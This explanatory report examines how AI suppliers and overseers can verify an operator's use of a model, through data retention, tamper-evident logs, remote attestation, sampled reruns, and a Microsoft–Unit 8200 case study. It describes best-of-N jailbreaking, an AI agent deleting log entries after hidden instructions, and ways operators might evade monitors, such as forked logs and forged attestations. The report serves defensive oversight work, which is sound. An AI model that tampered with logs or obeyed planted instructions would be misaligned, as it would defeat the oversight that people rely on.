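On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made data retention compulsory for two new models, the generally available Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. It calls them "covered models", which it judges to pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic or the cloud reseller must keep their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. Customers who wanted to keep their old terms had to stay on older models.

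Anthropic gave a technical reason for retaining conversations. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A single version may look odd but harmless, but the attack is easy to recognise when hundreds are seen together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and the company records each access in a log that it calls tamper-proof.

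Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests under zero retention. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. In early September Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for release in phases from the autumn.

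The headline of Willing's article overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days, and its list of models now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, designated on 9 November 2026. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option and does not offer it for the Mythos models.

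In both new systems, the customer can keep the stored prompts and answers in its own cloud account, where the supplier's software searches them for patterns of misuse. The systems differ in who learns of a suspicious pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the content if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. The announcement does not explain what Anthropic would learn from a flag.

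Either system would serve a bank well if an employee lost a password, but both work less well when the operator itself has decided to break a restriction. In Anthropic's design, the operator's own staff review the flag that incriminates it. In OpenAI's, an outsider at least learns that something happened, but has to rely on the operator for the details. The operator could also try to tamper with the stored conversations, since they are in its own account, so the supplier would need a way to detect missing or altered entries.

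Neither system would necessarily detect a profile of Visser's neighbour. Anthropic's announcement lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials as examples of what Anthropic looks for. A request to summarise someone's case files resembles neither. If the agency's supplier wants its monitoring to cover the ban on profiles, it has to write a separate test and obtain the case status from the agency.

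OpenAI has kept the right to end a customer's zero-retention exemption for a particular model and store the content in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can also have people review the content that its classifiers flag. It must notify the customer in writing before doing either, so a customer that was breaking the rules would have time to stop or move its requests to another supplier.

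### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Cloud hosts usually promise not to read what their customers store. A case involving Microsoft shows how far a host can enforce a restriction while keeping that promise. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and in 2025 journalists accused Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, of doing this on Azure.

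Fortune had earlier described Associated Press findings that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm to help, and they interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

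On 6 August the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The sources said Unit 8200 used a segregated area of Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the military had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

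Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians and described its work with the unit as cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on data storage or processing. But one intelligence source thought that staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them that it had run out of room on its own servers and that the files were audio.

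Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), gave employees the first results on 25 September. He wrote that the investigators had examined only the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's content. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions.

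Smith's message did not state outright that anyone had broken the terms. But Davies and Abraham (2025), who reported the story for the Guardian, write in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the terms.

By then the recordings had reportedly left Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's findings, says the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes and that Israel moved it out of the EU immediately after the August article. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services, but the published accounts do not confirm that it arrived there.

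Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 with the same main findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that nobody working for Microsoft or Covington looked at the stored data, so the investigation could not establish what it contained or how the military had used it. The company promised to review contracts with security agencies more strictly before signing them, to review how it oversees staff security clearances in some countries, and to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Many of its other agreements with the ministry continued, including licences for Windows and Office.

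The head of Microsoft Israel had left the month before. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. If it was not, the subsidiary may have known much more about that use than the part of Microsoft responsible for enforcing the terms.

### What a host can learn without reading content

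A host needs records of each customer's use to bill correctly. 11,500 terabytes would cost $345,000 a month at the $0.03 per gigabyte assumed for the agency's log, and a finance department would probably notice a charge that large. The host also knows which country the data is in and whether the customer buys transcription or translation. It may learn what the customer is trying to build from emails and support requests.

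None of these facts proves mass surveillance. A film archive might store just as much, and a call centre might transcribe millions of calls. The combination becomes suspicious when a signals intelligence unit stores huge quantities of audio and buys tools to translate it. Even then, the records would not show whose calls the unit had recorded or whether a court had approved the interception. A host would have to examine the content, ask the customer or find a witness.

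Business records also seem to be better for testing an allegation than for finding a violation. Microsoft's first review relied on interviews and documents and found no breach. Its second began with an article that named a unit, a location and a type of data, and it found supporting evidence in about six weeks. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The first review may also have been less thorough, since Microsoft had a financial reason not to look too hard. +972 Magazine reports that Microsoft's internal documents from 2023 valued the partnership with the unit at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

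A host would learn almost nothing about the welfare agency's violations from billing records. The tool reads roughly 2,000 GB of case files each month, and the 100 forbidden requests would account for 200 MB of that, or 0.01%, so the bill would look the same without them. Billing records can expose a violation that uses a whole data centre, but a caseworker's search for her neighbour's file takes no more computing power than a permitted search.

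Unlike most overseers, the host can shut the system down without going to court. But if the customer then moves to another cloud, the original host can no longer see even how much data the customer stores.

### Models on the operator's own machines

Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the Israeli ministry's government cloud, which other companies provided. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only the systems it could observe.

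When an operator runs an AI model on its own computers, the supplier receives no prompts for its classifiers to score and cannot compare one customer's requests with another's. Any safeguards the supplier ships with the model run on machines the operator controls, so a skilled administrator may be able to remove them. The supplier also cannot suspend the service. It can terminate the licence, but the operator's copy of the model will keep working. The supplier may face the same limits when its model runs on a classified government network.

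How much a supplier can still observe depends on whether it knows its customer. A company that installs a model in an agency's server room can negotiate for regular reports and a right to inspect the site. Inspectors could read the logs, interview caseworkers and compare the number of requests with the number of cases. They would still have to trust the agency to show them every machine, unless the hardware itself could provide evidence.

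If the developer publishes the weights, it may not know who is using the model. Anyone can download a copy and pass it on, and the developer has no user account to inspect or close. The licence is still binding, but the developer has to find the licensee before it can enforce it. Some conditions are easier to check than others. A listed company's financial accounts might show that it has passed the $20 million revenue threshold in Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence, and anyone who opens its product can check whether it displays the required name, but a clerk's use of K3 to compile a file on a neighbour would not appear in any public document.

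Many organisations run open-weight models on rented machines, so an outside party can sometimes still observe their use. The host has billing records and can act on a complaint. A reseller that offers an open model through its own API can observe more, since it receives the prompts and could screen them much as OpenAI does.

Beyond that, an overseer depends on what outsiders notice. Customers spotted Kimi inside Cursor's product, and Offlimits found the fault in Grok by using it, but both products were available to the public. The output of an internal system usually stays inside the organisation, and an outsider who does see it may be unable to tell which model produced it. If one in fifty of the people profiled at the welfare agency found out and complained, the supplier would hear about two of the 100 violations a month, probably too late to learn much about the other 98.

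Moving the model in-house would also end the comparison between the application's log and the supplier's count, because the agency would produce both. The contract could require the agency's software to send a copy of each log entry to an outside party within seconds. A manager could not then change an old entry unnoticed, but could still run a second copy of the model that sent no entries.

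## Making a log that cannot be quietly altered

Several people at the welfare agency might want to alter its log. A caseworker who looked up a neighbour might ask a friend in the IT department to delete the entry. A manager who ordered the profiles could have administrators remove all 100 entries before the supplier's inspection, or have the software set up so that it never records them. An AI agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the log might also delete entries, either because a document it read contained hidden instructions or to free up disk space.

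The defence needed depends on how much of the system the person altering the log controls, and when that control began. The friend in IT has access to one server and can act only after the search has taken place, while the manager may control the software, the keys and the staff from the first day. Almost any of the methods below would expose the friend, but exposing the manager requires evidence kept outside the agency's control.

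### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string called a *hash*. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An overseer who holds the hash of a log entry can therefore check later that the entry hasn't changed, even without having seen its contents before.

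In a *hash chain*, the software computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

- h(1) = H(entry 1)
- h(2) = H(h(1), entry 2)
- h(3) = H(h(2), entry 3), and so on.

Suppose entry 500,000 records that someone searched for a neighbour without giving a case number, and a friend in IT later adds one. The entry no longer produces the hash stored beside it, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them also breaks the chain.

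*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain of this kind in a prototype that records the actions of AI agents. The researchers edited or deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later entry depended on that one.

That result holds only if the attacker leaves the later hashes alone. The friend could recompute all the hashes from entry 500,000 onwards. At 4 kB per entry, this means hashing about 2 GB, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a minute, and the rebuilt chain would have no break. A hash chain that only the operator holds is therefore weak evidence that the log is unaltered. But if the supplier received the latest hash on Friday evening, the agency can't change anything written before then without producing a hash that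 differs from the supplier's copy. The supplier has to store only 32 bytes, and it learns nothing about the people in the files.

### Replacing the key after every entry

A machine that can't send hashes to an outsider all the time needs some protection between contacts. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a method for this:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A(0).
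2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a *message authentication code*, a tag that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and destroys the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500,000 finds only the key for the next entry. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or make valid tags for altered earlier entries. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property *forward integrity* in 1997. The trusted machine still has A(0), from which it can compute every key and check every tag.

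The method also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the same secret, so the intruder can't read earlier entries. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys to some types of entry and withhold others. When a log is complete, the logging machine writes a closing entry, which prevents an intruder from deleting the end and presenting the rest as the complete log.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an intruder takes over a machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either; that requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

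The method also depends on the logging machine following the procedure correctly when it writes the log, as Kelsey acknowledged in a message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*. The welfare agency's manager could have the software keep a secret copy of A(0), then use it to recreate every key and rewrite the whole log. If the software did destroy the keys, a manager who decides only in June to falsify the entries for May is too late. Forward integrity therefore protects well against intruders, hijacked agents and people who turn dishonest later, but not against an operator who planned the deception from the start.

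### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the start, so it must keep proving to outsiders that it has changed nothing. A hash chain makes these proofs large. To show that one entry belongs to a chain of 1,000,000, the agency would have to send the hashes of all later entries, on average 500,000 hashes or 16 MB.

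A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that a proof needs only a few of them. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, which is the *root*. Trillian, a program for running such logs, uses the same structure, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. For eight entries, where h(1–4) means the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, the tree looks like this:

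| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h(1–8) |
| Groups of four | h(1–4), h(5–8) |
| Pairs | h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6), h(7–8) |
| Single entries | h(1), h(2), h(3), h(4), h(5), h(6), h(7), h(8) |

The agency signs each root and gives it to the supplier. A *digital signature* is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check, so the agency can't later deny having issued the root.

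An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the agency sends the entry together with h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The supplier then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3 to get h(3).
2. It combines h(3) with h(4) to get h(3–4).
3. It combines h(1–2) with h(3–4) to get h(1–4).
4. It combines h(1–4) with h(5–8) and compares the result with the signed root.

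If somebody has added a case number to entry 3 since the agency signed the root, h(3), h(3–4) and h(1–4) all come out differently, and the comparison in step 4 fails.

The agency might rebuild the entire tree around the altered entry and sign a new root, and inclusion proofs against that root would then succeed. To expose this, the supplier needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the supplier holds the root from when the log had six entries. The agency sends h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The supplier combines h(1–4) with h(5–6), which should give the old root. It then combines h(5–6) with h(7–8) and the result with h(1–4), which should give the new root. If the agency altered entry 3 in between, no value it sends for h(1–4) can pass both checks, because the original value gives only the old root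 and the altered value gives only the new one.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and takes up 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 kB, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the welfare agency makes about 1.7 requests a second if its caseworkers work 160 hours a month.

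None of this works unless somebody checks the roots, because an operator that knows nobody will ever examine a root can alter everything beneath it. Suppose the agency's application sends the supplier the hash of each new entry, and a manager later has 100 entries removed. If the supplier asks for inclusion proofs for a random 1% of the entries, it has about a 37% chance of missing all 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If it samples 5%, the chance falls to 0.6%. But sampling saves little, since proofs for all 1,000,000 entries would total only 640 MB a month.

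The same tree can also be used to check that the operator has left nothing out of the results of a search of the log. Crosby and Wallach label each entry and carry the labels up the tree, so that each branch's label shows whether it contains a flagged entry. The hashes cover the labels too. The agency could flag every search for a person without an open case. If the supplier asked for all the flagged entries, the agency would send them and, for each branch without any, a single hash labelled "none". If the agency relabelled a branch to hide a search, the root would no longer match. The supplier could therefore be sure it had every flagged entry without reading the others. However, the agency has to choose the labels when it starts the log, and its own software applies the flags.

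Labels also help when an operator has to delete entries at the end of a retention period. The agency can remove the expired entries and prove that it removed no others.

### Different logs for different overseers

An operator can keep two versions of the log, which is known as a *fork* or a *split view*. The welfare agency might show its auditor all 1,000,000 entries but show the supplier only 999,900, leaving out the 100 forbidden requests. Each version would have a valid root, and every inclusion and consistency proof within it would succeed.

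The deception fails if the auditor and the supplier compare roots. The agency has signed both roots, but it can't produce a consistency proof between them because the shorter log isn't an earlier version of the longer one. Crosby and Wallach suggest that overseers share the roots they receive with one another, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper.

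Certificate Transparency, a public system of logs built on Merkle trees, faces this problem on a large scale. Its logs list the certificates that vouch for the identity of websites, so that a site's owner can discover a certificate issued to an impostor. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised the danger of split views and called for users to exchange roots, but left the method for later. Website owners have a reason to check these logs and are able to read them. The people named in the agency's log can't read it, so comparing roots depends on a few overseers who may never speak to each other.

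*Witnesses*, independent organisations that countersign each root, make the comparison automatic. An overseer accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness can refuse to sign unless the operator proves that the new root is consistent with the last one it signed. Suppose a root needs signatures from four of five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if k of n witnesses must sign, a fork requires at least 2k − n of them to be careless or dishonest. Witnesses see only hashes, so a confidential log can use them.

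A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time, which keeps an agency from backdating a log. If someone complains in June about a search in May, the agency can't write a new log for May and pretend it is old, because the new log would have no timestamp from that month. But the authority will sign any hash it receives, so an agency that was already keeping two logs in May could have had both stamped.

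An operator can also write its roots to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, verifiers detected none of ten forks from the log alone, but all ten when they compared the log with roots on a blockchain. At the prices the researchers assumed, recording one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The agency would pay about $23 a month on the cheap network. The researchers consider using a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on an intermediary that both trust. The agency and its supplier can name one in their existing contract.

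Vendors' claims to prevent split views need careful reading, because "non-equivocation" can mean something narrower. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) uses the term to mean that two different sequences of records can't end in the same hash, and proves this. An operator could still give two overseers different sequences, each with its own hash.

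### False entries and missing entries

The methods so far cover only what happens to an entry after the software has written it. If a caseworker types the number of an open case while searching for her neighbour, the proofs will show only that nobody has altered the false number since. In NovaFabric, a prototype that seals a record of everything an AI agent did during a task, whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it.

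The proofs also do not show that the log is complete. If the software received nine requests but recorded only eight, the tree of eight entries still passes every test. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee completeness, because their recorder cannot detect actions that bypass it.

Putting the recorder where the logged system can't avoid it partly solves the problem. The welfare agency could place a gateway between the AI tool and the case files, and give the database password only to the gateway. The agent would then have to request files through the gateway, which would record each request on a machine where the agent had no account. This protects the log from the agent and the caseworkers. A manager could still have someone reconfigure the gateway, unless it ran in a trusted execution environment, which isolates code from the machine's owner and lets an outsider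 check which code is running.

Sequence numbers expose some gaps. If the log contains requests 417 and 419, an overseer will ask about 418. But a logger that numbers only the entries it writes will produce an unbroken sequence even if it skips requests. The caseworker's application could instead number requests before the logger receives them. It would be better still for the supplier to number them, because the agency controls the application.

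The best evidence of a missing entry is a count that the operator doesn't produce, such as the supplier's billing records. If the agency runs the model itself, a company that manages its network could count connections to the model's server without reading their contents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes another design, Notarized Agents, in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the call. At the welfare agency, the database of case files could issue the receipts. If each request used twenty files, 100 unlogged requests would leave 2,000 receipts without a matching log entry.

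Those 2,000 receipts would be only 0.01% of the month's 20 million, so the overseer has to match them to log entries one by one, as with the supplier's bill. The receipts also have to go to someone outside the agency, because a manager who can delete log entries can probably delete receipts too. Even then, the receipts would not reveal a second model that worked from copied case files.

### Delay, crashes and heavy use

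A log is more complete if the software saves each entry to disk before it lets the action proceed. If an answer appears on the screen first, a crash a moment later may leave no record of it, and a caseworker could cause the crash on purpose by unplugging the machine. But waiting for the disk takes time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured this delay in RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that checks each request against a policy and logs the decision.

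RuntimeGuard gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, showing whether the record had reached the disk. In its fast mode, RuntimeGuard hands the record to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. If the welfare agency's server kept thirty seconds of entries in memory, a power cut during working hours would erase about 50 of them. In its safe modes, RuntimeGuard returns the decision only after the operating system reports that the record is on the disk.

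RuntimeGuard and three other 2026 prototypes differ widely in what they measured:

| Prototype | Built by | Measured cost | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | One independent researcher | Median of 0.14 ms per request in fast mode, 16 ms in safe mode | In fast mode, records still in memory during a crash |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Three academic researchers | Median of 0.048 ms per event, against 0.020 ms for plain logging | Actions that bypass the recorder |
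| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | One developer | At most 61.6 uploads a second, with 1% taking 26.8 seconds or more | Events that arrive when the local queue is full |
| Constant-size evidence (Kao) | One author, at a company with patent applications on the method | Average of 0.028 ms per event | Not tested |

The authors tested their own systems, mostly on artificial data, so the figures are a rough guide to what an operator would experience. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard because the released prototype of the earlier version did not reproduce the performance claimed in its paper, which is a reason for caution about such figures.

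Hashing adds little delay. In the Agent Flight Recorder, it accounts for most of the 0.048 ms needed to record a typical event, while a language model can take seconds to answer. One event in a hundred takes about 30 ms because the recorder then prepares a root for the blockchain, but an operator could run that step in the background.

Writing to the disk takes much longer. RuntimeGuard handled about 27,000 requests a second in fast mode and about 240 in safe mode. Much of the 16 ms delay was spent waiting, because four workers shared a log that accepts one record at a time. The delay was about 4 ms with one worker and 32 ms with eight, while the number of requests per second hardly changed. The welfare agency's 1.7 requests a second are far below what safe mode can handle, so it has no good reason to use fast mode. A supplier with thousands of requests a second would need to use several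 logs, or to write records in batches and hold back each answer until its batch was on the disk.

RuntimeGuard stops if it can't write a record. NovaFabric is designed so that recording never holds up the agent, so it drops or summarises events under a stated policy if the collector is unreachable or the local queue fills up. That is sensible for a company that mainly wants to find faults in its agents, but it is risky for monitoring a restriction, because an agent or a user could try to hide an action by flooding the queue first. Stopping has a drawback too, since a full disk at the welfare agency would leave caseworkers without the tool until somebody freed up space.

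NovaFabric lost nothing in a load test with 314 machines, although some uploads were very slow. Incomplete coverage was a bigger problem. The prototype recorded every model and tool call it was supposed to, but it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence required across ten test scenarios, because it does not yet record some kinds of event.

Ordinary software faults can lose more log entries than a dishonest employee would risk deleting. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a single-author study of another prototype, Jing (2026) found that records disappeared without warning when several processes wrote to the same log file at once. Two processes lost 9.66% of the records and eight lost 31.32%. At the lower rate, the welfare agency would lose about 97,000 entries a month, probably including about ten of the 100 forbidden requests. Jing made the processes take turns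 and forced each record onto the disk, which eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

A fault like this also helps anyone who deletes entries, because a manager can blame the gaps on the software. An operator should therefore test the log under heavy use before relying on it, and have an overseer keep the results. If the log lost nothing in the test, the agency will find it much harder to blame a missing entry on the software.

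## Proving which model ran, and where

An administrator at the welfare agency could replace the approved model with a cheaper one, or with a copy that never refuses requests, while the log still recorded the approved model's name. The hashes would not reveal the false entry, because they only detect changes made after an entry is logged.

Suppose the agency moves the tool onto its own servers and the supplier sets four conditions. The agency may run only release 4.2, only with the filter that refuses searches without a case number, and only on machines inside the country. It may retrain the model on its own files, but only up to a fixed amount of computing. The supplier can learn little from the caseworkers' requests about whether the agency is meeting these conditions, so it needs evidence about the machines.

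| Condition | Possible evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the approved version | A signed measurement of the software, or a rerun of logged requests | A second machine that neither check covers |
| Filters on | The same measurement, if it includes the filter's settings, or a rerun of logged requests through the filter | Requests that bypass both the filter and the log |
| Only in a permitted country | The delay of a signal to the chip and back, or an inspection | People who use the chips from abroad |
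| Only below a given scale | Counters in the chips, or power meters | Computing on machines that nobody meters |

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* produces a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor closed to the machine's owner. The check has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware up to the AI application. The combined result is the *measurement*, and changing one line of the filter would change it.
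2. The overseer sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, using a private key that ordinary software can't read. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't replay last month's statement.
3. The overseer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published value for the approved release.
4. If the two match, the overseer sends something the machine needs for its work, such as the key that decrypts the model. It encrypts this key so that only the TEE it has just checked can read it.

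Without the fourth step, the agency could show the supplier a compliant machine and use a different one to serve its caseworkers. If the supplier delivers release 4.2 only in encrypted form and gives the key only to attested machines, an ordinary server can't run a copy of the files. This can't work for a model like Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights unencrypted.

The supplier also has to decide what the measurement covers. If the filter reads its on/off setting from a file outside the measurement, an administrator can switch the filter off and the machine will still pass. If the weights are outside the measurement, they can be replaced in the same way. A match proves only that the approved software is running, so an approved filter that misses half of the forbidden requests will still pass.

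### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses remote attestation in a service that answers requests too demanding for the AI models on customers' phones and computers. The restriction is Apple's own promise that nobody at the company can read the requests and that no server keeps them after answering. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a customer's device checks this before sending anything.

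Each of the original servers contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the keys for decrypting requests and prevents anyone from copying them. The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Apple publishes the measurement of every production release in a tamper-evident public log. The customer's device compares the server's attested measurement with that log and encrypts the key to its request only for servers that match. If Apple ran an unlisted version, that version could not read any requests.

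Apple also publishes the software itself so that outside researchers can look for flaws, but it may do so up to 90 days after the release enters the log. A fault could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, and attestation helps to show this. An overseer of the welfare agency could also use attestation to show that the server runs a logger that records every request. If a manager reconfigured the attested logger to skip the profiles, its measurement would change and the machine would lose its key.

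In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). The new servers use Intel processors, Nvidia chips and a Google security chip, so Apple now has to rely on attestations from other companies' hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps its own append-only ledger of every machine and requires attestation from at least two *roots of trust* for any component that could leak customers' data. A root of trust is a piece of hardware whose signatures the checker has to accept without further proof. The two come from independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, Nvidia or Google would fail, as InfoQ (2026) points out. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

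The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, which would let outsiders compile the published source code into exactly the program that runs on the servers. If that is right, researchers can still examine the program itself, which matches the attested measurement, but machine code takes much longer to read than source code. A supplier that expects an auditor to approve a filter could ask for a reproducible build in the contract.

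### When the operator owns the machine

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs, each using an *interposer*, a small device placed between a computer's memory and its motherboard. Teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, and teams from KU Leuven and Birmingham built Battering RAM, with devices that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks work only with an older type of memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, published in October, works with the current type.

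TEE.fail also undermines attestation of AI chips. Its discoverers, quoted by SecurityWeek, say that Nvidia's attestation relies on the TEEs of Intel and AMD processors, so breaking those TEEs also breaks it. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. The attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

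Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newest attack. This limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since a thief would first have to get into the data centre. But an overseer needs protection against the operator. The welfare agency has the keys to its server room and the administrators' passwords, so it already meets both of the attacker's requirements. With a forged attestation, it could report release 4.2 while running something else, and the supplier's computer would send it the decryption key.

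One remedy is to keep the machines away from the operator. If a cloud company hosts the tool, the agency's manager would need help from that company's staff, who gain nothing from the profiles. Another is to make tampering visible. Apple photographs the components of each of its own servers at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also prevents anyone from directing a particular customer's requests to a chosen server, so a thief who broke into one would get only a small share of the traffic. This would not help against an operator that had tampered with every server.

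Attestation on the agency's own machines still has some value. An IT employee who wants to hide one search is unlikely to buy an interposer, and an agency that buys one could hardly claim the change was a mistake. But if the agency's management is the suspect, the supplier should want a check that doesn't depend on a secret inside the agency's hardware.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An overseer with its own copy of the approved model can rerun some requests from the log and compare the answers. This can also expose substitutions that nobody intended to hide. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched the reference version's use of tools by only 61 to 72%. A common reason for such differences is *quantization*, storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and money.

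The two answers will often differ even if the operator has done nothing wrong. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of AI chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then change too. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model set to always choose the most likely word gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

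Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by comparing the answers word by word. A model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token *i* a score, ℓ(i). The software then adds some randomness and picks the token with the highest total:

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

Here T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and g(i) is a random number. If the operator records the *seed*, the starting value for its random numbers, the overseer can generate the same g(i). The overseer feeds the logged prompt and answer into the approved model and, at each position, subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if the approved model would have picked the logged token. If the log has "approved" with a total of 7.30 where the overseer's copy would have picked "granted" with 7.31, the difference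 of 0.01 may well come from rounding. A difference of 3 suggests that the operator used another model or other settings.

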